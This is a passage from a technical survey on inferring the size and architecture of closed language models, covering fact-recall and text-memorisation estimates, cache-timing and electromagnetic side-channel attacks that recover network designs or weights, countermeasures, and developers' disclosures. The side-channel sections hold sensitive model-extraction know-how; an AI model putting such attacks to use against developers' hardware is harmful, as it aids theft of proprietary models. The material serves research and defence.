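Li originally chose the rule that best fit the open models. With a half-point penalty, removing the floor lowers R² only from 0.920 to 0.878, but it lowers the estimate from 8.3 trillion parameters to 3.1 trillion. Such a small difference in fit is weak grounds for choosing between estimates so far apart. Li concluded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models.

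In July 2026, Li released a revised paper that gives ranges and removes the penalty for wrong answers, which makes the floor irrelevant. It also drops 89 flawed questions and uses 93 open models. The new line is *A* = 0.159 log<sub>10</sub> *N* + 0.242, with an R² of 0.910. When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two and 86% within a factor of three. The central estimate for GPT-5.5 is now 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

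Even these ranges may be too narrow. Li excluded some open models that refused too many questions or that later training had apparently damaged, and a closed model could have the same problems. A separate fit to 100 open models had an R² of only 0.815, probably because it included the excluded models.

The central estimates are not stable either. The no-penalty rule gave 7.6 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 in Li's reply but 4.7 trillion in the revision. Dropping the flawed questions moved estimates for leading models by less than 5%, so other changes must explain most of the fall. The revised paper also contradicts itself in places. It puts the estimate for Nemotron-70B at 490 billion in the text but 86 billion in the full results.

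### What affects a score besides size

**Training data.** The argument gives only a minimum size, because a large model's training data may not have included the facts in question. A huge model trained mostly on code and mathematics could score poorly. Estimates can also be too high. Li's line puts DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, at 1.5 trillion. This is consistent with the storage limit, since 284 billion parameters could hold 568 billion bits even at 2 bits each. The line reflects how many facts models of a given size typically store, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash apparently stores more.

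The typical score for a given size could also change over time. Li found no statistically significant improvement in scores among open models of the same size released between 2023 and 2026, and took this as evidence that facts don't compress. The best estimate was a gain of 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. But a gain of 0.13 points a month would make a model look almost 30% larger than an equally large model from a year earlier, and a gain of 0.33 points would make it look nearly twice as large.

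**Distillation.** A student model has to store the facts it learns from its teacher, so distillation doesn't remove the storage limit. But a small model could look large if its teacher's answers taught it an unusual number of obscure facts. There is little evidence either way. Two models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 were estimated at 1.7 and 0.5 times their true sizes, but they are a weak test because DeepSeek used R1's answers mainly to teach existing Llama and Qwen models to reason.

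Refusals are a much larger problem, because a model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that doesn't know under Li's revised scoring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15% of the tier 5 questions, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, declined 85%. Their overall scores were 72.6% and 51.1%, which would make the newer model about 22 times smaller. Hermes 3, an open model with 405 billion parameters, was estimated at 22 billion. It got 7% of tier 5 right and almost none wrong, so it must have declined nearly all the rest.

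Bringing back the penalty only shifts the advantage from models that guess to models that decline. With no penalty, the estimate is 2.2 trillion parameters for GPT-4.1, which nearly always guesses, and 0.54 trillion for Claude Opus 4.7, which often declines. With a one-point penalty and the floor, the estimate is 1.2 trillion for both.

Reasoning before answering can't supply a fact that the model never stored, but it can help the model recall one or change whether it declines to answer. Reasoning raised scores by an average of only 2.3 points across 30 pairs of results with and without it, but the effect on individual models ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but its estimated size is 181 billion without reasoning and 2.2 trillion with it.

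A search tool would invalidate the method, because the model could take answers from a web page instead of its weights. Li argues that the tested models weren't secretly searching, since none got more than about 28% of tier 7 right. This is reasonable evidence against routine searching, though a model that searched occasionally could still have gained a few points.

The models' wrong answers in Li's data provide another check on the estimates. Versions built on the same weights often invent the same wrong founding year, which unrelated models rarely do. Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 gave the same wrong answer to eight of the nine hard questions that both got wrong, and Anthropic describes 4.1 as a post-training update. The two should therefore be the same size, but with reasoning on, Li's line gives about 210 billion parameters for Opus 4 and 847 billion for Opus 4.1.

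### Completing sentences from famous books

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tests memory by giving a model a few words from a famous text and asking for the next one. For example, a model that remembers *Hamlet* should follow "be or not to be that is the" with "question". This leaves less room for refusals than asking about obscure facts.

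The test uses 37 texts, including *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the US Constitution, because practically every developer's training data should contain them. It also uses four little-known texts to measure how well the model predicts words it probably hasn't memorised. Nikolić takes 100 fragments of each of six lengths from every text, asks the model for the next word in five ways, and counts the answer as correct if any of the five attempts is. Each model answers 123,000 prompts.

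The result is a profile of 444 numbers per model. Nikolić reduces it to a single index, *z*, using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of measurements that differs most between models. Among 19 dense open models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, size in billions followed

$$\hat{N} = 41.18\,e^{0.62z}$$

with an R² of 0.95. When Nikolić held out each model in turn, every prediction was within a factor of two of the true size. That test is easier than it looks at the top of the range. The only two models above 124 billion parameters are Hermes 3 and Hermes 4, which are both fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B, so holding one out leaves its near-twin in the fit.

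A second test compares two models. It averages the differences in their accuracy across the 37 texts, then randomly flips the signs of those differences to see how often chance would produce such a large average lead. If this happens less than 5% of the time, the test counts the more accurate model as larger. About 91% of these classifications were correct among the dense models.

Nikolić's explanation is that size limits how much of the texts a model can memorise. This can't be literally true, because all 37 texts together would fit in well under 100 million parameters at 2 bits per parameter, and the smallest model tested has 8 billion. A more likely explanation for why larger models do better is that they memorise more from the same number of passes over a text. How often the texts appeared in training should therefore matter too.

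To check that the models had similar exposure to the texts, Nikolić compared how they ranked the texts from best to worst remembered. The rankings agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.91, but they could have been identical even if one developer had trained on every text twice as often as another.

### Lower bounds for mixture-of-experts models

Since an MoE model uses only some of its parameters for each token, Nikolić reasons that it can't remember more than a dense model with the same total. The estimate from the dense models should therefore never exceed the MoE model's total size:

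$$\hat{N} \le N_{\text{total}}$$

To be safe, Nikolić halves the estimate. The final lower bound is the higher of this halved figure and the size of the largest dense model that the target beats in the direct comparison. For 16 open MoE models, the bounds ranged from 11% to 86% of the listed sizes.

| Model | Listed size | Estimate before halving | Final lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000B | 667B | 405B |
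| MiMo-V2-Pro | 1,000B | 198B | 111B |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 670B | 434B | 405B |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400B | 118B | 111B |
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 176B | 302B | 151B |

The last row, WizardLM-2 8x22B, breaks the inequality because its estimate of 302 billion parameters is well above the listed 176 billion. Halving the estimate gives a bound of 151 billion, which is below the listed size. Even that bound may be too high, because 176 is simply 8 × 22, and the eight experts share their attention layers. WizardLM-2 8x22B is a fine-tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B, which Li lists at 141 billion parameters, and the bound exceeds that figure.

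The inequality fails for the same reason that Li's method overestimated DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The curve shows how much a typical dense model of a given size remembers, and some models remember more. Nikolić's estimates therefore usually fall below the true size, but they aren't guaranteed to.

These bounds also can't show that two models are the same size. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all have a bound of 111 billion parameters, which Nikolić takes as a sign that OpenAI had stopped making its models larger. But MiMo-V2-Pro has the same bound and a trillion parameters, so OpenAI's models could have grown ninefold without the bound changing.

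The method needs only text, but it can't be used on models that always reason, such as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Nikolić requires reasoning to be off because a model that reasons first might work out the next word instead of remembering it.

### Rival estimates for three closed models

The table lists the estimates for three models, including those based on price and speed. Li's revised paper gives no size for GPT-4o, so the figure here comes from applying the revised formula to GPT-4o's score of 65.4%.

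| Method | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and price (Erdil) | about 0.2T | – | – |
| Price alone (Premoli and colleagues) | – | 11T (3.5–38T) | 46T (14–150T) |
| Obscure facts, first version | 0.72T | – | 5.3T |
| Obscure facts, corrected by the two researchers | – | – | 1.4T (0.2–8.0T) |
| Obscure facts, revised (Li) | 0.39T (0.12–1.2T) | 1.1T (0.3–3.4T) | 1.6T (0.5–5.1T) |
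| Famous texts, before halving (Nikolić) | 0.14T | 0.16T | 0.87T |
| Famous texts, lower bound (Nikolić) | 0.11T | 0.11T | 0.43T |

For Claude Opus 4.6, the memory tests are compatible with about half a trillion to five trillion parameters. The estimate from price alone is far outside that range and is probably wrong, given the problems with that method.

The two memory tests give size estimates for GPT-5.4 that differ sevenfold. The estimates don't strictly contradict each other, because Nikolić's tend to be too low for MoE models and GPT-5.4 may be one. But they differ on how much OpenAI's models have grown, with GPT-5.4 nearly three times the size of GPT-4o by Li's estimates and barely larger by Nikolić's.

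### Checking the estimates against disclosed sizes

The best test would be a closed model whose developer later revealed its size. Elon Musk has given sizes for a few of the Grok models developed by his company, xAI. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reported that he told investors Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4, which implies 3 trillion for each of the older models. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) reported that a new 1.5-trillion-parameter model was about three times the size of the one xAI was then offering. If the older model was Grok 4.20, it had about half a trillion parameters.

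These statements are imperfect evidence, because nobody outside xAI has confirmed them and *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* had earlier listed Grok 4 at 1.7 trillion parameters. xAI has released the weights of Grok-1 and Grok-2, but neither Li nor Nikolić tested those models.

Two Chinese models, MiMo-V2-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, can serve as further checks. Li tested both but did not list their sizes or use them to fit the line, while Nikolić lists both sizes. The size estimates come from applying Li's formula to the models' scores.

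| Model | Disclosed or listed size | Estimate from Li's revised line | 90% range | In range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 3T | 2.1T | 0.6–6.6T | yes |
| Grok 4 | 3T | 2.0T | 0.6–6.3T | yes |
| Grok 4.20 | about 0.5T | 0.69T | 0.2–2.2T | yes |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | 1T | 0.30T | 0.09–0.95T | no, slightly too low |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.67T | 0.15T | 0.05–0.49T | no, too low |

Each Grok estimate is within a factor of about 1.5 of the disclosed figure, which is encouraging. The estimates also correctly show Grok 4.20 as much smaller than Grok 4. Musk had given the sizes of Grok 3 and Grok 4 before Li's paper appeared, so these weren't blind predictions, but Li didn't use those sizes to fit the line.

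Refusals probably explain both misses. DeepSeek-V3.1 declined about 60% of the tier 5 questions and MiMo-V2-Pro more than 40%. An outsider can see how often a closed model declines, and so can tell when an estimate is likely too low, but not by how much.

Five models are too few to show that the method beats a simple guess. Guessing one trillion parameters for every model, with the same factor of 3.2 either way, would have put all five sizes in range. That guess benefits from hindsight, but it shows how easily a range this wide can contain the true size.

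Newer Grok models could provide a harder test. Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* describes Grok 4.5 as built on a 1.5-trillion-parameter model. 凤凰网's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Musk as saying Grok 4.8 has 2.5 trillion parameters. Neither Li nor Nikolić tested these models. If Musk's figure is right, running Li's questions on Grok 4.8 would show whether the line still holds for a model larger than any open model used to fit it.

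## Reading architecture from shared hardware and electromagnetic emissions

Someone who can run a program on the same processor as a model, or hold an antenna near that processor, can time each of the model's layers separately, while a customer using an API can only time the whole network. Researchers have recovered almost the entire design of small networks this way, but nobody has shown that it works on a leading closed model in a data centre.

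### Why a computation reveals its design

Most of a network's computation is matrix multiplication. When a plain layer processes *B* inputs together, it multiplies a *B* × *N* matrix of inputs by an *N* × *M* matrix of weights, where *N* is the number of values coming in and *M* the number going out. This takes *B* × *N* × *M* multiplications. Doubling *M* doubles the multiplications and the weights the chip has to read, and keeps the chip busy for roughly twice as long.

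The chip has to finish one layer before it can start the next, so its activity comes in bursts. In a transformer, the same group of bursts repeats once per layer, so an observer can find the model's depth by counting the groups. Widths are harder to infer because the length of a burst depends only on the product of the layer's dimensions. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs takes about as long as one with 2,000 of each. To tell them apart, the observer has to measure something besides duration or compare the signal with recordings of known layers.

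### Counting blocks on a shared processor

Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2018), in *Cache Telepathy*, showed how to measure the dimensions separately. Their attacker runs an ordinary program on the same processor chip as the network's software. The two programs share a cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used code and data. When the network's software runs a routine, the routine's code enters the cache, and the attacker can detect this by timing their own program's memory accesses.

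Software for multiplying large matrices cuts them into blocks that fit in the cache and runs the same routines on every block. The attacker knows the block size, so counting the blocks in each direction gives the dimensions. OpenBLAS, one of the two libraries in the study, makes the last two blocks equal in size and smaller than the rest. Suppose a full block has 100 rows and the attacker counts five blocks. If the last two each take 70% as long as a full block, the matrix has 3 × 100 + 2 × 70 = 440 rows.

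Yan and colleagues attacked two image-recognition networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Both consist mainly of convolutional layers, which slide small filters over an image, and software often turns this into matrix multiplication too. If the previous layer has *D* filters and the current layer's input matrix has *k* rows, the current layer's filters are *R* pixels wide, where

$$R = \sqrt{k/D}$$

The filter width *R* has to be a whole number, which helps when a measurement is imprecise. For one layer of ResNet-50, the attack measured *D* as 118 but could only place *k* between 68 and 384. A width of 1 would make *k* 118, and a width of 2 would make it 472, so the filters had to be one pixel wide.

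In the conference version of *Cache Telepathy*, Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2020) report that the attack cut the number of candidate designs from 5.4 × 10¹² to 16 for the different layers of VGG-16, and from 6 × 10⁴⁶ to 512 for the different modules of ResNet-50. In bits, the uncertainty fell from 42 to 4 for VGG-16 and from 155 to 9 for ResNet-50.

The size of the starting search space depends on what is counted. The figure for VGG-16 is 352⁵ combinations, based on 32 possible filter counts and 11 possible filter widths for each of five distinct layers. It applies only if the attacker already knows the number and types of layers. The 2018 version counted all 16 layers and started from 4 × 10³⁵ combinations, yet ended with the same 16 candidates. The number of candidates left is therefore a better measure of the attack than the size of the reduction.

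The attack worked less well with Intel's MKL library, leaving 64 candidates for VGG-16 and 6,144 for ResNet-50. Those results also required the attacker to share some memory with the network. A variant without that requirement left 5.7 × 10¹⁵ candidates for ResNet-50 on MKL. The attacker then has to train the candidates to choose among them. If each took two GPU-days at $3 per GPU-hour, training 512 would cost about $74,000.

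Yan and colleagues ran the experiment on a four-core desktop workstation, with both programs under the same operating system. They relied on earlier research to argue that an attacker could get onto the right chip in a commercial cloud. Their attack targeted a general-purpose processor (CPU). Networks commonly ran on CPUs in 2018, but large language models now run mostly on GPUs and similar accelerators.

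### A probe above Google's Edge TPU

The Edge TPU is a small Google chip for running neural networks on devices instead of in data centres. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) recorded the chip's electromagnetic emissions while it ran 18 vision models, from MobileNet V1 with 28 layers to EfficientDet-Lite0 with 242.

Kurian and colleagues considered about 5,500 possible configurations for each layer. Two layers can combine in about 30 million ways, and each further layer multiplies that number by about 5,500. To avoid testing every combination, they worked through the network one layer at a time. They ran their own test networks on the device, one for each configuration of the first layer, and kept the configuration whose signal best matched the target's. They then did the same for the second layer, so two layers took about 11,000 test networks instead of 30 million. Each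 layer takes about three hours, so a 242-layer model would take about a month.

The average accuracy was 99.91%, and 14 of the 18 models were read without error. For MobileNet V2, the only error was reading a layer's 965 outputs as 963.

However, this figure leaves out part of the architecture. Many networks have layers that combine the previous layer's output with that of a much earlier one, and the signal doesn't show which earlier layer. Kurian and colleagues could sometimes identify it by setting weights in the target network to zero, which few real attackers could do. For the accuracy tests, they assumed that the attacker would guess these connections correctly.

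The attacker also needed the device itself, with its fan and heat sink removed. They had to be able to run their own networks on it and choose the target's inputs, but they didn't need to see the target's outputs or know anything about its design beforehand. The Edge TPU handles only one input at a time, so batching didn't complicate the signal.

### Radio signals from consumer GPUs

*Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents ModelSpy, a system that infers a model's architecture from across a room. Parts of a GPU constantly emit radio waves, and their strength varies with the chip's memory traffic, which depends on the layer it is running. ModelSpy records these waves with an antenna and a radio receiver small enough to hide in a backpack. A neural network converts the recording into a list of layers and their settings, such as filter widths or the number of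 attention heads.

Training this network takes many recordings with every layer labelled, and these are laborious to make. Xiao and colleagues therefore trained it first on memory activity from 2,300 designs, because they could log that activity automatically inside their own GPUs. They then adapted it to the noisier radio signal with recordings of another 260 designs.

They tested ModelSpy on 260 designs that were not used to train it, running on five models of NVIDIA gaming card. The designs included variants of the image networks AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, and of BERT, an early transformer for text. The first row of the table gives averages over all five cards. The rows on distance, walls and WiFi cover only the RTX 3060 Ti.

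| Conditions | Layer types correct | Layer settings correct |
|---|---|---|
| Antenna at 1 metre | 97.6% | 94.0% |
| Antenna at 5 metres | 86.7% | 81.7% |
| Antenna at 7 metres | 42.3% | – |
| Antenna behind a concrete wall | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| WiFi router 1 metre from the target | 88.4% | 80.7% |
| Trained on a different generation of GPU | 70.5% | 67.7% |
| Trained on networks in PyTorch, tested on TensorFlow | 66.9% | 65.3% |

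Xiao and colleagues report that ModelSpy works from up to six metres away. The headline figure of 97.6% is the share of moments in a recording that ModelSpy matched to the right type of layer, not the share of architectures it recovered. Its layer lists needed an average of about one correction per seven layers, with one per five for ResNet-101 and about one per eleven for the BERT variants.

The attacker doesn't need to know the network's family or the batch size in advance, but the last two rows show how much it helps to own the same kind of GPU and know which software the target uses. ModelSpy also performs worse on designs unlike those in its training data, such as layers with filters of an even width.

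*Kraken* used a more modern language model but did not try to recover its architecture. The researchers recorded electromagnetic emissions from an RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, running Llama 3.2 1B, an open-weight model with about a billion parameters. They picked up a signal at 25 cm and, through a sheet of glass, at 100 cm. The recordings clearly showed how many tokens the model generated, and they also showed that larger batches took longer.

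*Kraken* assumes the architecture is already known and tries to recover the weights, with only limited success at a distance. The researchers made 2 million recordings at 100 cm and assumed that the attacker already knew seven of the eight weights in a group. Among 5,106 candidates for the eighth weight, the true value ranked first, fifth and twelfth in three different matrices. They say exploiting the distant signal is not yet practical.

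### From one chip to a data centre

In all of these experiments, the network ran on a single chip, but a frontier model doesn't fit on one. At one byte per parameter, the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro take up 1.6 TB, which would fill 20 H100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. A developer can give each chip some of the layers, or split every matrix so that each chip holds a slice of every layer. If eight chips shared each matrix in a model with a width of 7,168, someone who read one chip perfectly might measure a width of 896, and would have to know about the other seven chips to get the right answer. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas for models on several GPUs, but leave this to future work.

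Batching makes the signal harder to read but doesn't completely hide the architecture. The batch size is one of the three dimensions of a matrix multiplication, and the weights fix the other two. An attacker who could measure all three, as in *Cache Telepathy*, could ignore the batch size. An antenna mostly reveals durations, so a large batch can look like a wide layer. ModelSpy worked with batches of 64 to 784 inputs, but the batch size presumably stayed constant during each recording, whereas a busy chatbot service adds and removes requests all the time.

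A data centre would also be a much noisier place to record. A single WiFi router lowered ModelSpy's score by nearly nine percentage points, and a data centre may have thousands of identical chips inside metal cases, running the same model slightly out of step. The attacker would have to get within a few metres of the right machine. A technician could do that, but might find it easier to copy a configuration file.

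Attacks through shared hardware don't require anyone to enter the building, but the attacker's program has to run on the same machine as the model. The risk is therefore low when a developer fills whole servers with its own model, and greater for smaller models on rented machines. *CloakLM* (2026) describes attacks that send traffic over a server's shared connections and infer properties of the model from the delays. It treats them as relatively weak because they reveal only coarse properties such as size or architecture, but these are the properties that an attacker inferring architecture wants.

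Two other findings suggest that shared machines leak in more ways than the one *Cache Telepathy* used. In *MoEcho* (2025), the attacker tracked how heavily DeepSeek-V2 Lite, a small mixture-of-experts model, used its experts. The aim was to expose users' data, but a similar signal might help someone count the experts in an unknown model. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) concerns leakage between separate GPUs in one machine, which giving each customer their own GPU may not prevent.

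Xiao and colleagues argue that ModelSpy would extend naturally to large language models. They show recordings of Llama and of what they label ChatGPT, but they don't report reconstructing either model. The ChatGPT recording presumably came from a stand-in, because OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own servers. Their best evidence comes from BERT, which is far smaller than any current frontier model.

If any property of a frontier model leaked this way, it would probably be the number of layers. When every chip holds a slice of every layer, each chip repeats the same pattern once per layer, regardless of batch size. This is an extrapolation from much smaller models, and speculative decoding would complicate the count by mixing in the draft model's layers. For a model such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.6, hardware signals currently add nothing to the estimates based on its answers and prices.

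### Phones, cars and local machines

These attacks are much more realistic against devices that people can take home. Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, who also recorded an Edge TPU, argue that physical access allows attacks that aren't feasible in a data centre. The owner of a drone or a car can open it, place a sensor against the chip and record the same computation thousands of times. The model on such a device often runs on a single small chip and serves one user.

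*BarraCUDA* (2023) names smart cameras, autonomous vehicles and drones as products that face this risk. Its attack recovered weights from a convolutional network on a small NVIDIA GPU made for such devices. *Kraken* later made this kind of attack more efficient and extracted all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. Because these attacks work at close range, a closed vision system in a car is a far more plausible target than GPT-6 Astra.

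Many language models that run on personal computers are open-weight, so their architecture is often already public. Recent attacks on local language models target the user's text instead. *SLAC* (2026) recovers prompts and responses on Apple computers through a cache that the CPU and GPU share, using the attacker's own copy of the model. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) also targets prompts and output. These attacks suggest that local language models leak quite detailed signals, which could help an attacker infer the architecture if a company shipped a closed model on a laptop or phone.

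### Countermeasures and their costs

Defenders can keep other programs away from the model's hardware, block the emissions, or make the signal misleading.

| Measure | Cost or weakness | Proposed or discussed by |
|---|---|---|
| Keep different customers off the same server | Large loss of throughput | Yan and colleagues |
| Divide the cache between programs | Some slowdown, because each program gets less cache | Yan and colleagues |
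| Stop programs from sharing memory pages | Blocks only one form of the cache attack | Yan and colleagues |
| Shield the hardware with metal | Stops distant antennas, but not someone who can open the device | *Kraken* |
| Jam the radio signal | Disrupts WiFi, because the leak covers 5 to 6 GHz | Xiao and colleagues |
| Run dummy networks alongside the real one | Slower answers and higher costs | Xiao and colleagues |
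| Add dummy steps between layers at random | Extra computation | Kurian and colleagues |

Most of these are suggestions, and their proponents did not measure the overhead on a large language model. Kurian and colleagues propose merging layers to disguise the design, but this may be less effective than it sounds. Xiao and colleagues found that ModelSpy lost little accuracy when software merged common steps, as long as its training data included merged layers.

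Confidential computing uses the chip's hardware to isolate a program's memory from everything else on the machine. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of the technique, cites a reported slowdown of 4–8% on H100 GPUs, though most tests used models of 70 billion parameters or fewer. Isolation protects the contents of memory, but another program may still be able to observe the model's pattern of memory use. According to the survey, nobody has systematically studied how much transformers on protected hardware leak this way.

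Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, warn that manufacturers release new kinds of AI chip before anyone fully understands how they leak information. A developer that serves its model from its own data centre can reduce the risk cheaply, since it probably already uses dedicated machines in metal racks behind locked doors. A company that sells a device can't keep the buyer away from the chip, so it must rely more on disguising the signal, which slows the device and shortens its battery life.

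## What developers' documents say about architecture

Developers publish long documents with their leading closed models, but these contain very little about architecture. Google says Gemini 3 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model but gives no dimensions. OpenAI's account of how it trained GPT-6 Astra doesn't name a design. Yet both companies publish nearly every dimension of their open-weight models. Since August 2025, European law has required developers to record a closed model's architecture and parameter count for regulators, who must keep the information confidential.

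### How developers stopped publishing dimensions

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, lists the dimensions of all eight sizes of the model.

| Version | Layers | Width | Attention heads | Width of each head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350M | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 64 |
| 1.3B | 24 | 2,048 | 24 | 128 |
| 13B | 40 | 5,140 | 40 | 128 |
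| 175B | 96 | 12,288 | 96 | 128 |

Readers can check GPT-3's published dimensions against its parameter counts. Each layer has about 4*d*² parameters in its attention step and 8*d*² in its feed-forward step, where *d* is the model's width. The largest version has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so its layers hold 96 × 12 × 12,288² parameters, or about 174 billion. The embedding table brings the total close to 175 billion.

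The same kind of check turns up two apparent mistakes. A standard transformer's width is divided among its heads, so the number of heads times the width of each should equal the model's width. The 13-billion-parameter version has a listed width of 5,140, but 40 × 128 is 5,120. The 1.3-billion-parameter version has a listed width of 2,048, but 24 × 128 is 3,072. In the second case, the error is probably in the number of heads. Carlini and colleagues measured a width of 2,048 on babbage, the API model whose test scores match this version, and the parameter count comes out at 1.3 billion with 16 heads but at 1.5 billion with 24.

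Brown and colleagues also gave the amount of training text (300 billion tokens), the share from each dataset, and the computation used (3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations for the largest version). Google was just as open about PaLM in 2022. Its paper listed 118 layers and a width of 18,432 for the version with 540 billion parameters.

OpenAI broke with this practice in March 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* described GPT-4 as a transformer trained on public and licensed data and then adjusted with human feedback. It left out the model's size and the rest of its architecture, along with the hardware, the training compute, the training method and how OpenAI built the dataset. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models. It also said it planned to give more technical detail to third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value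 of openness.

Two months later, Google published the *PaLM 2 Technical Report*, which withheld the model's size and architecture. The report did state that the largest PaLM 2 model was significantly smaller than the largest PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters, but was trained with more compute. CNBC soon reported a figure of 340 billion from internal documents, which is consistent with that description, and wrote that the companies cited competition as their reason for not disclosing more.

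Developers still disclosed some details. When Google introduced the first Gemini models in December 2023, it gave the sizes of the two smallest, 1.8 and 3.25 billion parameters, which it had built to run on phones. It also named multi-query attention, in which all the heads share one set of keys and values, as an example of the efficient attention it used. It did not give sizes for the larger models, Pro and Ultra.

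### Two closed models and two open ones

The table compares two closed models with two open-weight ones. The GPT-6 Astra entries come from the data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), except for the context length (the amount of text a model can take in at once), which comes from the product listing *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The Gemini 3 Pro entries come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). Gemma 4 26B belongs to Google's open-weight family, and Kimi K2 is a 2025 model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI described in a technical report. A dash means that OpenAI's section or Google's card does not give the property.

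| Property | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemma 4 26B | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design family | – | Sparse MoE transformer | MoE transformer | MoE transformer |
| Total parameters | – | – | 25.2B | 1.04T |
| Active parameters | – | – | 3.8B | 32.6B |
| Depth | – | – | 30 | 61 |
| Width | – | – | 2,816 | 7,168 |
| Experts used per token | – | "a subset" | 8 of 128, plus 1 shared | 8 of 384, plus 1 shared |
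| Attention | – | – | 25 sliding-window layers, 5 global | Multi-head latent attention, 64 heads |
| Context length (tokens) | 1,050,000 | 1 million | 256,000 | 128,000 |

OpenAI's section has three paragraphs. In the first, OpenAI says that it used diverse datasets and filtered them, partly to remove personal information. In the second, it explains that reinforcement learning taught the model to reason before it answers. In the third, it warns that scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. The card opens with a summary of seven points, all about safety, from hacking ability to resistance to manipulation. OpenAI revised the card several times in September 2026, but according to the change log, it revised evaluations and added other products.

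OpenAI says it monitors all of Astra's external tool use for signs of misalignment, at "significant compute cost". If the model's price covers that cost, estimates of its size based on price will be too high.

Under "Architecture", Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro describes the model as a transformer with experts that handles text, images and sound natively. The card cites eight earlier papers on mixtures of experts, but the models in those papers differ too much to help narrow down the design. Mixtral, for example, picks two of eight experts for each token, while the largest Switch Transformer picks one of 2,048. Google also says that developments in the architecture contributed to better performance, but doesn't name them.

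"Native" support for images is a similarly vague term. Many models process images with a separate network, called an encoder, which passes its output to the main network. Most of the Gemma 4 family works this way, but the 12-billion-parameter version has no encoders and takes in raw patches of image and sound. Google calls the whole family natively multimodal, so the phrase can describe either design.

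Google discloses far more about its open models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* links to a technical report as well as the weights. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* describes how the 26-billion-parameter version alternates two kinds of attention. In 25 of its layers, each token can attend only to a window of recent tokens, and in the other five it can attend to the whole text. *Gemma 4 26B A4B IT*, a page from the cloud company Vultr for customers who want to run the model, lists the window as 1,024 tokens and the model's width as 2,816.

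As with Qwen 3.5, this arrangement would lead anyone who timed the model from outside and assumed that every layer used global attention to infer too few layers, in this case perhaps five instead of 30.

### Training data and compute

Google lists the kinds of data used to train Gemini 3 Pro: public datasets, crawled web pages, licensed data, data from users of its products, data from its own operations and workforce, and AI-generated synthetic data. It does not say how much of each it used. It also names the hardware (its own TPU chips) and the software (JAX and Pathways).

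Open-weight reports usually give a number of tokens, from which a reader can calculate the training compute. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. Two are for the multiplication and addition when the model processes the token, and about four are for working out how to adjust the weights. This gives

$$C \approx 6\,N_{\text{active}}\,D$$

where *D* is the number of training tokens. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the main training run took about 6 × 32.6 billion × 15.5 trillion, or 3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is roughly ten times as many as GPT-3. For Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-6 Astra, the documents supply neither of the two numbers on the right-hand side.

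### Tokenizers and context length

Developers are more open about the properties that customers need to know. Almost every product listing gives the context length, because people who build on a model have to know how much text fits into it. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* lists 1 million tokens for Google's newer model, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. Context length is a poor guide to size, though, since Gemini 3.8 Flash, a cheaper model, also has a limit of 1 million tokens.

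Customers pay by the token, so they want to count tokens in advance. OpenAI has published the tokenizers of several closed models as open-source code, including those of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which have vocabularies of about 100,000 and 200,000 entries. Google disclosed the tokenizer of the closed Gemini 2.0 indirectly, in its report on Gemma 3, an open model that uses the same tokenizer, with 262,000 entries. Anthropic instead offers a service that counts the tokens in a request, so customers can predict their bill without seeing the vocabulary.

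### The trail from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 3 Pro

A reader who wants to know the architecture of Gemini 3.8 Flash has to open six documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) refers to *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), which refers to *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026). That document refers to the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card*, which refers to the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), which refers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro. The Gemini 3 Pro card has one paragraph on the model's mixture-of-experts architecture.

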